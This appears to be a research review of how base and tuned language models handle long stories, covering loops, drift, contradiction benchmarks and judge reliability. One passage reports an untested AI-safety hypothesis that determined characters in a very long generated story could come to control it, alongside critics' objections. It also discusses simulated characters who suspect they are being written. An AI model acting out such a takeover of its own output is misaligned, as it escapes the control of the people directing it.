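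Tutone and colleagues found that a model judge favored AI stories more than human readers did. Their blind test used 100 stories by people on Reddit and 100 by five language models. Readers rated the two groups about equally, with the AI stories ahead on only two of eleven qualities. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. On the human stories alone, its ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with readers' ratings (0.01).

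EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a popular benchmark that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to rate stories on 22 criteria, has a similar problem. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 out of 100 and *New Yorker* fiction 78.6. Two amateur collections got 60.9 and 45.8, so the judge ranked the human sources sensibly but put the AI above all of them. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the AI stories, unlike the magazine stories, were written for the benchmark's prompts.

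Sui and colleagues propose a different measure, in which a model reads a story sentence by sentence and guesses the ending 100 times at each point. More wrong guesses count as more tension. On average, 77% of guesses were wrong for *New Yorker* stories and 63% for those by leading AI models. This avoids relying on a judge's taste, but it would be risky to use on base models, because an ending unrelated to the story is also hard to guess.

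Other studies found closer agreement between model judges and people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on such preferences, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, and models trained on them reached 78%. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89.9% of a sample of 100, nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (91.6%).

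Part of the disagreement comes from what each test measures. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) concludes that model judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree with people only moderately or weakly about individual stories. Adding more judges may not improve that agreement, since the judges in *HoWToBench* (2026) agreed closely with one another even though some agreed very poorly with human experts.

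The evidence that model judges are reliable is weakest for long texts. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compared model ratings of 150 new novels with their average Goodreads ratings. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 read a book in one pass, the Kendall correlation was about 0.05, which means that, ignoring ties, they put two books in the same order as readers did about 52% of the time. Judging chapter by chapter raised this to about 58%, and a small model trained on reader reviews reached 64%. These judges date from 2024, and ranking published novels is harder than telling a coherent story from a broken one. Still, the results give little reason to trust a model to judge a whole book.

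A newer study, *From Personas to Plot* (2026), used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini to judge stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers checked a sample and found the judgments generally consistent with their own reading. But for the editorial notes, they decided whether they agreed with a problem the model had already pointed out, which can catch false alarms but not problems the model missed.

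Human readers disagree too. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) gave up on comparing their methods directly by reader preference because a reliable answer would have taken too many ratings. A comparison of long stories therefore needs several readers per story and enough stories to average out differences in taste.

### A possible experiment at 10,000 words

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of a base model and its tuned version on stories of 10,000 words or more. Work on stories of that length, such as *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, compares writing methods and uses only tuned models. The public Olmo 3 checkpoints would make this comparison possible, since 10,000 words fit easily in their context window.

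Researchers could commission 40 new openings of about 1,000 words, so that no model has seen them. The base model and the final tuned model would each continue every opening, both on its own and with the same written instructions added. The tuned model would get the instructions through its chat template. This design would include the combination missing from *Narrative Flattening*. Running the two intermediate checkpoints as well would show at which stage any difference appears.

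Each combination would produce five stories per opening at the same temperature and p, plus a smaller set at other temperatures. The researchers would keep every story and count it as a result, even if it stopped after 3,000 words or turned into a list of writing prompts. Five stories per opening are enough to calculate a Vendi Score, which would range from 1 to 5.

For the human test, a program would pick one story at random from each set of five, giving 160 stories from the two main models. Three readers would rate each story without knowing where it came from and mark where they would have stopped reading. At 250 words a minute, a story takes 40 minutes, so the test would take about 320 hours of reading, which is a lot but feasible.

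The readers would also count contradictions, with help from a program such as the checker that *Lost in Stories* (2026) uses for its ConStory-Bench tests. They should count separately for each 2,000 words, to show whether either model gets worse as the story goes on. They should also count how often the story returns to an established fact. A base model that keeps switching to new characters might contradict itself very rarely only because it never mentions the old ones again.

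## What happens when a base model continues a story for a long time?

In one of the longest recent tests of base models writing alone, *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) gave three models only an opening sentence, such as one about a baker whose count of the loaves is different every morning. Each story ran to 4,500 tokens, or roughly 3,400 words. The sampler blocked the token that ends a document, so the models had to keep writing.

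The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, stopped writing a coherent story within a few hundred tokens and didn't recover. One run repeated "Highly recommended." for two thousand tokens. Others turned into a table of three-digit numbers or the answer key to an English exam. Claude Opus 5 judged short passages from ten runs and gave them an average of 2.5 out of 10 for coherence and 0.45 for surprise.

This was a harsh test because the model couldn't end its document when the story ended. On a web page, a footer or comment section often follows a story, so a model that has to keep writing must predict something similar. In a version that penalized repeated words, letting the model end one document and start another raised coherence from 4.4 to 5.7. The runs therefore don't show how often a story of natural length fails.

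Reports of long continuations describe loops, jumps to another scene or genre, gradual changes in a character, and characters who suspect someone is writing them. The evidence for loops is by far the strongest.

### Repetition loops

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied loops in Pythia, a family of small base models from 2023. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always took the most probable next token. The model fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. The rate was 99% for a much smaller Pythia model and 83% for a larger one.

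Each repetition made the next one more likely. The mixture formula suggests that this happens because a text that contains the same line three times is probably the kind of document that repeats it a fourth time. Mahaut and Franzon also looked at the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads became much more active once the text contained two copies of the same passage. It seems that one process starts the loop and a copying process then helps keep it going.

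Random sampling helps only partly. With nucleus sampling at a p below 0.5, nearly all continuations still repeated themselves, though often with different words. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain how the sampler can make it impossible to leave a loop. Suppose the token that continues the loop has probability 0.95. If the sampler allows every token, the story has a 5% chance of leaving the loop at this step. If p is 0.9, the looping token reaches the threshold by itself, so the sampler drops all the others.

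Chen and Wang tested this by repeating sentences and other fragments up to 200 times in the context of eleven tuned models. At a p of 0.9, for between 71% and 100% of the fragments, the sampler couldn't choose any token that would break the repetition during the last ten repeats. With no cutoff, such a token was still available for every fragment. They didn't test base models, but the mathematics is the same for any model. Ono Filho's sampler also had a cutoff, which excluded every token less than a twentieth as likely as the top one, so some of the endless loops may be due as much to the cutoff as to the model.

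A repetition penalty can break a loop. Ono Filho's version divided a token's probability by 1.15 for each time the token had appeared in the last 512 tokens, so five appearances cut its probability to about half. This removed the literal loops and raised the surprise score from 0.45 to 1.6, which is still low.

Tuned models also repeat themselves. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that 58% of the lines in a typical story by LongWriter-Zero-32B, a model tuned for long texts, were exact copies of earlier lines. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found in *From Loops to Oops* that when models had to list facts, tuning generally made them repeat themselves less but invent more. Within a single answer, models tended to move from correct facts to invented ones, then to repetition. A base model that can no longer continue the plot plausibly might do something similar, but Ivgi and colleagues tested only lists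 and biographies.

### Changes of scene and genre

OLMo-2-13B, another base model in Ono Filho's experiment, drifted between kinds of web text more than it repeated itself. In early trials, a model's text could contain 3,000 tokens of website boilerplate before Ono Filho inserted a new story sentence. The model then returned to boilerplate within about 20 tokens, because one sentence of fiction was weak evidence that the text was a story after so much boilerplate.

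Base models may also fail to start a story. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that they often responded to a story prompt with repetitive text or something that wasn't a story.

In *Situational awareness example*, Chakrabarti (2023) gives a user's account of sessions with code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5. In one, two robot inventors from Stanisław Lem's stories are discussing how to escape from a simulation when headings in capitals appear, such as "STARTING THE PREDICTION GAME". The dialogue then turns into a kind of game with increasingly nonsensical physics. Chakrabarti suggests that base models tend to jump around like this, particularly at high temperatures.

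In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang measured a more general form of this problem. They gave base models a writing prompt from Reddit and the first 128 tokens of a human-written story, then had them write up to 1,024 tokens. At each step they recorded the model's *entropy*, its uncertainty about the next token. The models' uncertainty kept rising as they continued the stories, while their prediction error on human-written stories stayed level or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this pattern in GPT-2.

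Cao and colleagues think rare tokens are the cause. If the sampler picks a token that was rare in training, the model must then continue unfamiliar text, which makes further odd choices more likely. Larger models are trained on more text, but they also learn more things that appeared only once. The results imply that making a model ten times larger reduces this error by only about 11% for prose, but by half for computer code. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the biggest current models.

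When a base model continues a story for a long time, its uncertainty can rise, or it can fall into loops, where its uncertainty is very low. These nearly opposite problems make the sampling settings hard to choose. Lowering the temperature reduces the rise in uncertainty, but it also reduces variety and makes loops more likely.

### How one error changes a story

The Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, about janus's work with GPT-3, describes a story set in the Victorian era in which a character takes out her cell phone. A human author who noticed this would delete it, but the model can only continue the story, and it predicts what would follow if someone had included the phone on purpose.

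An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose the text so far could be a period novel, a parody or dream, or a forum game in which players take turns adding sentences.

| Kind of text | Probability before the phone | Chance of a phone at this point | Product | Probability after the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period novel | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| Parody or dream | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0150 | 85% |
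| Forum game | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 11% |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.0176. A single word has almost ruled out the period novel, which had been the best guess. The model will now probably write something stranger, such as a scene where the heroine wakes up or the butler asks what century it is.

This happens even if the phone was a mistake, made because the model lost track of the date. Tuning may make models somewhat less likely to go along with an error. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how often models accept a contradictory belief in their prompt, though not in stories. Base models mostly accepted it at least as often as their tuned versions did, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted it more often than the base model.

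The story can still recover, because later text is also evidence of what kind of text it is. Suppose the next three paragraphs contain ordinary period detail, and each is five times as likely in a period novel as in the other two kinds of text. The probability of a period novel then climbs back to about 82%. But a model that assigns a high probability to parody will seldom write those paragraphs by itself, so recovery usually takes luck or a person's help.

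### Characters who suspect they are being written

According to janus, GPT-3's characters were most likely to question their world after a mistake like the phone. In fiction, an impossible object often means that the characters are dreaming or living in a simulation, so the model is likely to continue the story by having a character talk about this.

Loops can have a similar result. Astral Codex Ten describes GPT-3 writing "and" on line after line, then adding that the essay was about how to use GPT-2. The training data included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted its loops, so a remark about GPT-2 is a plausible continuation of a loop. In a forum comment, janus describes this as GPT-3 inferring that it is GPT-2. The wrong name suggests that the remark comes from those discussions rather than from direct self-knowledge.

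Chakrabarti saw characters in code-davinci-002's stories say that they were in a simulation, but they rarely discussed it further or acted on it. The prompts often suggested the idea. For example, the prompt with Lem's inventors began with one inventor announcing that they were simulated. Chakrabarti calls the findings "weak hunches". Nobody seems to have counted how often such characters appear in unselected stories.

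*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 8B can recognize its own writing by showing it its own texts and human texts and asking whether it had written them. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on four collections of texts, where guessing would give 50%. The tuned version scored between 52% and 66%.

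So this base model, at least, probably couldn't make its characters suspicious based on its own prose style. The test may underestimate the model, because base models are bad at answering direct questions. Janus's explanation doesn't require this ability anyway, because a phone in Victorian London is much easier to notice than a machine's prose style.

### Slow changes in a character

Persona drift in base models has the weakest evidence. No published experiment seems to have followed one character through thousands of words of a story written by a base model, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

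When a base model continues a story about a shy lighthouse keeper, random token sampling may lead her to snap at a visitor. Her rudeness is then part of the text, which makes another rude reply slightly more likely. After several such replies she may have become quarrelsome, although nothing in the plot caused the change.

A perfect predictor would not push characters in any particular direction on average. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, the first statement is equally likely to double the chance that the author is type A or cut it to zero, so the average chance doesn't change. Each article settles on one kind of author, but no kind becomes more common over many articles. For characters to drift the same way in story after story, either the model's predictions must be off or the sampler must change the probabilities, and both are common in practice.

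Some writers on AI safety suggest that a very long story could favor certain characters. A character who says "let me tell you the whole story from the beginning" makes it more likely that the next pages are about her. If clever, determined characters are slightly better at directing the story toward themselves, they might take up more and more of the text, until one of them controls nearly all of it. This hypothesis is based on intuition, and its supporters have no experiment to back it up.

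Critics object that people will turn capable models into agents on purpose long before a story does so by accident. They also point out that the model's weights don't change during the story, and that a character can build only on what fits in the context window. Finally, they question why a small bias would grow. If a story mentions too many green objects, the model could predict more of them, because the author seems to love green, or fewer, because the author has already used so many. The hypothesis depends on the bias towards determined characters reinforcing itself, as in the first case.

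The long runs described above give the hypothesis little support. They ended in loops, exam keys and footers, and Chakrabarti's characters didn't act on their supposed discovery. But the hypothesis is about models that can keep a text coherent, so these results can't refute it.

### How small risks add up

If each 250-word stretch of a 10,000-word story has a 3% chance of a lasting slip, such as a change of genre, the chance of no slip in all 40 stretches is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

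This assumes that every stretch has the same risk, independent of the others. Real risks probably cluster, because some openings are harder to continue than others. If half of all stories had no risk and the other half had a 6% risk per stretch, the average would still be 3%, but 54% of stories would have no slip. One slip can also make the next more likely, as the phone does.

The calculation also counts only slips that last, but a story can recover whenever the sampler leaves some probability on text that fits the original story. If a story that has gone off course has a 20% chance of recovering in each stretch, it will be off course only about 13% of the time in the long run. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for base models, though recovery was rare in Ono Filho's uninterrupted runs.

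### Loom and the choice of samples

janus built a program called Loom that makes recovery easy by putting a person in charge. It works like this:

1. The person types an opening.
2. The model writes several different continuations, perhaps four of 100 words each.
3. Loom shows them as branches of a tree.
4. The person picks one, and the model writes several continuations of that one.
5. If the story goes wrong, the person returns to an earlier point and takes another branch.

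A reader who sees only the finished story can badly misjudge the model if a person selected the passages. If 30% of the model's 100-word passages ruin the story, it would get through 40 passages alone less than once in a million attempts. If it instead writes four independent branches at every step, 160 passages in all, and a careful person keeps the best of each four, the odds are much better. All four are bad only 0.8% of the time, so the person reaches the end without going back in 72% of attempts.

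The most striking example in the Astral Codex Ten post is a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction generated with GPT-3. In it, Professor Quirrell explains magical books that contain many possible worlds, and Harry begins to work out how such a world comes into being. janus explored many branches in Loom and chose a favorite, and the blogger then quoted the best parts of it. The post calls this a "rigged demo". Because of this selection, the passage is good evidence of what GPT-3 could write, but not of what it usually wrote.

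Steering works much less well without a person's judgment. Ono Filho also had a program insert a new sentence, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", every few hundred tokens. This raised the surprise score of the following passages by 1.2 to 1.4 points compared with the repetition penalty alone. Three human readers rated 63 passages from an earlier version of the test, and they also found text with insertions more surprising, but less coherent, than text without them.

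The gain didn't extend to whole stories. When Claude Opus 5 scored each complete text, no method averaged more than 2.5 out of 10 for coherence, development, surprise or the linking of earlier and later parts. The program inserted the same four sentences in turn, and the model writing the stories had learned to repeat what it wrote the last time each one appeared. With insertions every 150 to 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages that followed were mostly copies. The judge had often rewarded these copies because it was given only the previous 600 tokens, and the original was further back.

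### Evidence that tuning makes little difference

Not every study finds a gap between kinds of model. In *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, Cavazza (2025) had five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters continue 10,000 very short stories about everyday life. An *isotopy* is a thread of related meaning that runs through a text. For example, "ship", "masts" and "seas" form a thread about sailing. Cavazza used GPT-4o to find the main thread in each story, then measured how much of the opening and of the continuation that thread covered.

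The thread covered the opening and the continuation about equally in all five models, but a story can stay on topic while contradicting details such as a character's name. Cavazza found no major difference between the instruction-tuned models and the others. However, three of the five were instruction-tuned, a fourth had extra training in storytelling, and Cavazza doesn't describe any of them as a raw base model. The openings averaged 45 words and the continuations 134, which is too short for most of the problems described above to develop. Cavazza also warns that models may become less stable beyond about 4,000 tokens.

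Ono Filho made a more direct comparison by having the tuned version of Qwen3-8B continue the same openings as plain text, with no chat template, a combination Li and colleagues didn't test. The tuned model did almost as badly as its base model, scoring 0.58 for surprise against the base model's 0.43. Some runs turned into multiple-choice exams, and in others the model tried to solve the opening sentence as a riddle. Tuned assistants may stay steady partly because of their chat template, although a test of one small model can't show how much.

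## How does a tuned assistant keep a long story together, and where does it fail?

Ono Filho's main base model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, lost its story within a few hundred tokens. A tuned Qwen3 model of the same size wrote stories averaging almost 3,000 words for ConStory-Bench, the benchmark in *Lost in Stories*, with about two detected contradictions per 10,000 words. The tests differ in many ways; in particular, the tuned model had detailed instructions and a chat template, and it could stop when its story was over. But the gap in results is large, and one explanation is that tuning teaches a model to write to a plan.

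### The implicit plan

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind *Narrative Flattening*) suggests that RLHF pushes a model towards certain fixed passages and leaves it free to vary the text between them. The paper calls this an implicit blueprint. Its reasoning is that a base model has to allow for every direction a document might take, while an assistant has to produce one good answer, perhaps hundreds of words long, which is easier if its later text is predictable.

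The researchers gave 80 short prompts to base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and sampled 100 continuations of each prompt from each model. Tuned models vary their wording less at the same settings, so they used a p of 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models, which made the overall variety similar. At 70 billion parameters, 44% of the tuned model's four-token runs were distinct, compared with 49% of the base model's.

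The tuned models still reused long passages. On average, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the tuned answers shared a 25-gram, roughly the length of a sentence.

To check whether these passages came in the same order, Li and colleagues lined up the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare proteins and DNA. They looked for *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same point in at least 20 of the 100 answers. When they asked a tuned model how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained several anchor spans in the same order. The base models' answers had no such structure. Tuned answers overlapped most at the start and the end, so answers that diverged in the middle tended to converge again.

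If an assistant wrote 100 stories about a lighthouse keeper, the anchor spans might be the words "the light had never once gone out", appearing in the second paragraph of 60 stories, and the same sentence about the keeper climbing the stairs, ending 70 of the 100.

Li and colleagues also measured how certain the models' next-token predictions were. On its own text, a tuned model gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well under 0.7 on both their own text and human text. A model that always gave the top token a probability of 0.9 would pick it ten times in a row 35% of the time. At 0.65, it would do so about 1% of the time. On human text, however, the tuned models' predictions were about as uncertain as the base models', or slightly more so.

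### Why would a plan need predictable text?

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which gives the value V of being in a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here a is a possible choice, R is its immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to the next situation s′. The number γ sets how much later rewards count. If every choice leads to the same random mix of next situations, planning is pointless.

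Suppose a mystery works only if the last chapter uses a clue from the first. Planting the clue makes the first chapter a little clumsier, which lowers the reward by 0.1, and using it at the end adds 1. With γ set to 1, a writer who is certain to use the clue gains 0.9 by planting it. If the later text is so unpredictable that the clue is used only one time in twenty, planting it loses 0.05 on average.

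This explains why predictable text would help a model that plans, but a model could also produce predictable text without planning. A tuned model may simply have learned some standard shapes for an answer, like the fixed openings and endings of form letters. The paper's most direct evidence for planning is weak. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one from a model's internal state. It did better for the tuned model's text than for the base model's. But three tokens is far less than a plot, and they point out that the tuned model's text is easier to predict anyway. A stronger test would alter the internal state early in a story and check whether the ending changes.

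The tuned models also got worse at predicting text they hadn't written. They had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections, including Wikipedia, news and even chats with assistants. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, and the tuned models still did worse.

In one of their tests, LAMBADA, a model reads a narrative passage and guesses its last word. The 7-billion-parameter base model was right 68% of the time and its tuned version 57%. For the 70-billion-parameter models the gap was only about one percentage point, but the tuned version still ranked an average of 8.6 wrong words above the right one, compared with 6.2 for the base model. So tuning had changed how the model ranked words, not only its confidence.

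### Does the finding apply to newer models and to fiction?

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 and OLMo, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The paper's example prompts ask about gene editing, stress, quantum computing, programming languages and working from home. Good answers to these questions have to make many of the same points. Almost any advice about stress will mention exercise, for instance, but a story about a teacher doesn't have to cover any particular points. The overlap in fiction could therefore be much lower.

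Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, repeated part of the work on newer models, and one of their tasks was writing stories. They measured the *branching factor*, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual choices. For a text of N tokens with total entropy H, it is:

B = exp(H / N)

Tuning made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings and the tuned model about 2.5. The main experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 and Qwen.

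Two other results from Yang and colleagues make the idea of a plan less convincing. The branching factor usually fell as an answer got longer, even in base models, and inserting unexpected text raised it again. They conclude that this narrowing comes mostly from a model continuing its own text and is separate from tuning. A base model also became more predictable when they started its answer with a few assistant-style words, such as "Sure". They suggest that the predictable paths already exist in the base model and that tuning mainly makes the model take them.

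Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models became less certain as they continued stories, which they attributed to rare tokens. Yang and colleagues used a p of 0.9, which excluded many of these tokens and may explain part of the disagreement.

So the narrowing also appears in newer models and in at least one story-writing task, but the more specific claim, that tuned models hold long stories together with anchor spans, still seems to be untested. Fixed phrases would be a poor way to manage a plot, which depends on who wants what and who knows what. In the small base models that Liu and colleagues studied, the story features mostly concerned characters, their actions, their emotions and their relationships. If assistants plan stories, the plan might also concern these things, and a search for repeated phrases would miss it.

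### ConStory-Bench

Whether or not assistants plan, researchers can count how often their stories contradict themselves. *Lost in Stories*, published in March 2026 by a team from Microsoft and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, does this on a large scale. The team took stories and writing requests from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn them into 2,000 prompts. Each asks for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. There are four tasks:

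- **Generation** (751 prompts) gives only a minimal situation.
- **Continuation** (432) extends the beginning of a story.
- **Expansion** (422) fills out a short but fairly complete plot.
- **Completion** (395) fixes the beginning and the end and leaves the middle open.

These tasks are more alike than their names suggest. The sample continuation prompt contains a description of an opening scene (a match in an online shooting game) and an instruction to write a whole story, but no text to continue.

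The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types in five categories.

| Category | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot elements | A label dates a donation to 1983, but a character remembers it from the late 1970s |
| Characters | Memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities | A man claims never to have seen a woman he spent time with earlier |
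| World | Broken rules of the world, ignored social norms, geography | Lady Emily takes out her iPhone in Victorian London |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | A patient's file and identity card give different names |
| Narration and style | Point of view, tone, style | The narrator switches from "I" to "he" within a scene |

### How well does the error checker work?

The checker is also o4-mini. For each category, it picks out passages that might conflict with something else in the story. It then compares them in pairs and decides whether each pair is a real contradiction. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason for the decision.

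To validate the checker, the team had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, between 14% and 17% on average, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, or about five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a careful editor would do.

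The checker is probably less reliable on ordinary stories. In the 200 test stories, it reported 72 errors that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story, although some of these may have been real mistakes by Qwen3. In the benchmark, it reported 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.09 for GPT-5. With totals this low, a few false alarms could make up much of a model's score.

Some of the published examples of detected errors are also doubtful. In one, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and later describes a night when the opera house was "alive with anticipation". The checker flags this as a contradiction, but the second passage could easily be a memory. In another, a hitchhiker says that he started a decade before the millennium and later that he has been travelling for about six years. Both statements are true if the conversation takes place in 1996.

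### How often do assistants contradict themselves?

The team tested more than 30 systems, most of them released in 2025. This is a selection:

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
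| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, with about one detected error per eleven stories. GPT-4o had the same rate per story, but its stories were only about a seventh as long. The benchmark includes no stories by people, so it can't show how these figures compare with those for a novelist's first draft.

Many assistants also failed by stopping too early. About two-thirds of the stories by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 8,000 words, compared with fewer than 15% for the other general-purpose models. GPT-4o never passed 3,000 words. Errors rose roughly in line with length, but the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48).

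Most models made more errors when inventing a story from a minimal situation than on any other task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on this task and 0.39 on continuation. GPT-5 instead did worst on completion, where it had to reach a fixed ending. Mistakes about facts and timelines were the most common for most systems. Stories with factual errors also tended to have errors about characters and the world, but style errors occurred independently of the other types.

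A low error rate doesn't guarantee a good story. In *POLARIS*, LongWriter-Zero mostly repeated its own lines, and a repeated line adds to the word count without contradicting anything. *Lost in Stories* also ranks systems on each prompt by w/(1 + e), where w is the number of words and e the number of errors. By this measure, a 13,000-word story with one error ranks above an error-free story of 6,000 words. LongWriter-Zero came third of the 21 systems in the main comparison.

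### Where do the errors fall?

For each contradiction, the checker noted where the story first stated the fact and where it contradicted it. Average figures for four of the seven types that the paper analyzes are:

| Type of error | Fact first stated | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 23% of the way through | 49% | 30% |
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |
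| Point of view | 14% | 12% | 5% |

In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 30% is about 2,700 words. Errors of geography and time therefore depend on details from much earlier in the story, while confusion about point of view arises within a scene or even a paragraph.

The team concludes that most contradictions come between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, though by its own averages most come slightly earlier. This is surprising, because later passages have more facts to contradict. If the two conflicting statements in each contradiction were placed at random, the second would come two-thirds of the way through on average. Perhaps assistants introduce most details near the start and soon use them again, or perhaps the checker, also a language model, misses more errors near the end.

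The team also measured how uncertain two tuned Qwen3 models were while they wrote. This uncertainty, or entropy, was 12% to 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. The team suggests that a program could use high entropy as a warning and have the model check itself. But factual errors involve names, dates and numbers, which are harder to predict than most words, so entropy may be higher in these passages even when the facts are right. It would be fairer to compare wrong dates with correct ones.

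Other evidence suggests that a model's probabilities contain useful information about coherence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compared events that fit a story with events that don't. All the models it tested gave the incoherent events a lower probability. An assistant can still write such events, because a sampler sometimes picks unlikely tokens.

### How do assistants compare with human writers?

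*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares people with assistants directly, but only in very short stories. People and five tuned models wrote about the same 60 sequences of film images. Average story length ranged from 76 to 203 words, depending on the writer and the instructions.

The researchers combined five measures into a narrative coherence score: how much a story keeps returning to the same people and things, how varied the links between its parts are, how often it changes topic, how steadily its characters appear, and how well its characters match the pictures. With the original short instructions, people scored 0.50, four of the models scored between 0.41 and 0.46, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.32. People did better than the models on every measure except the match with the pictures, which they followed less literally.

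Length probably explains some of this gap. The first measure divides the average number of mentions per person or thing by the number of people and things mentioned, then applies tanh to keep the result below 1. A story that mentions four things five times each gets tanh(5/4), or 0.85. A story twice as long that mentions eight things five times each gets tanh(5/8), or 0.55, although it is no less coherent. With the short instructions, the models' stories were more than twice as long as the human ones. When people wrote longer stories from longer instructions, their result on this measure fell from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. Their overall score was then 0.48, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

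The types of link between sentences are more informative. People more often linked one part of a story to the next by cause, while the models mostly linked them by time ("this happened, then that happened"). Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes from these results that models' stories lack the underlying coherence and creativity of human ones. That goes further than the evidence, which is small differences in captions a few sentences long. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning causes the models' preference for linking by time.

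### What do planning and memory programs add?

Many systems for long fiction surround the assistant with other software. *From Personas to Plot* describes one called Magnet, which produces stories of 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). It writes one paragraph at a time:

1. For each character, a model proposes an action based on the character's description, the current goal and the recent story.
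2. A second model, the critic, sends back actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character.
3. Claude Opus 4.7 acts as the narrator, choosing among the actions and writing the paragraph.
4. The program updates a structured record of the story's facts, using only the actions that the narrator chose.

Suppose Lucia is hiding a letter. The record has an entry for her holding back evidence. When she shows someone the letter, the program changes that entry to false and adds another showing that she has disclosed the evidence. Every later step receives the updated record, so the models don't have to work out from 80 pages of prose whether the letter is still secret. The record serves the same purpose as the private notes that helped models stick to one illness in Baldelli and colleagues' experiment.

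The program also keeps the story from stalling. The developers noticed that characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the program replaces any goal the characters haven't reached by then. After about 40 steps, the goals themselves began to lead to similar events, so every 40 steps the program moves the story to a different area of life, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. In this system at least, strong models needed outside help to keep a plot moving.

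Two other models acted as editors. They listed problems and gave scores out of 100 for the whole story, for sampled sections and for sampled sentences. These are the averages for five stories at each length:

| System | Problems, 20 pages | Problems, 100 pages | Score, 20 pages | Score, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, simple prompting | 208 | 201 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| StoryWriter | 120 | 106 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
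| StoryBox | 105 | 105 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| Magnet | 84 | 86 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Magnet without the critic | 109 | – | 78.1 | – |
| Magnet without the record of facts | 117 | – | 76.4 | – |
| Magnet without changes of goal | 120 | – | 78.4 | – |

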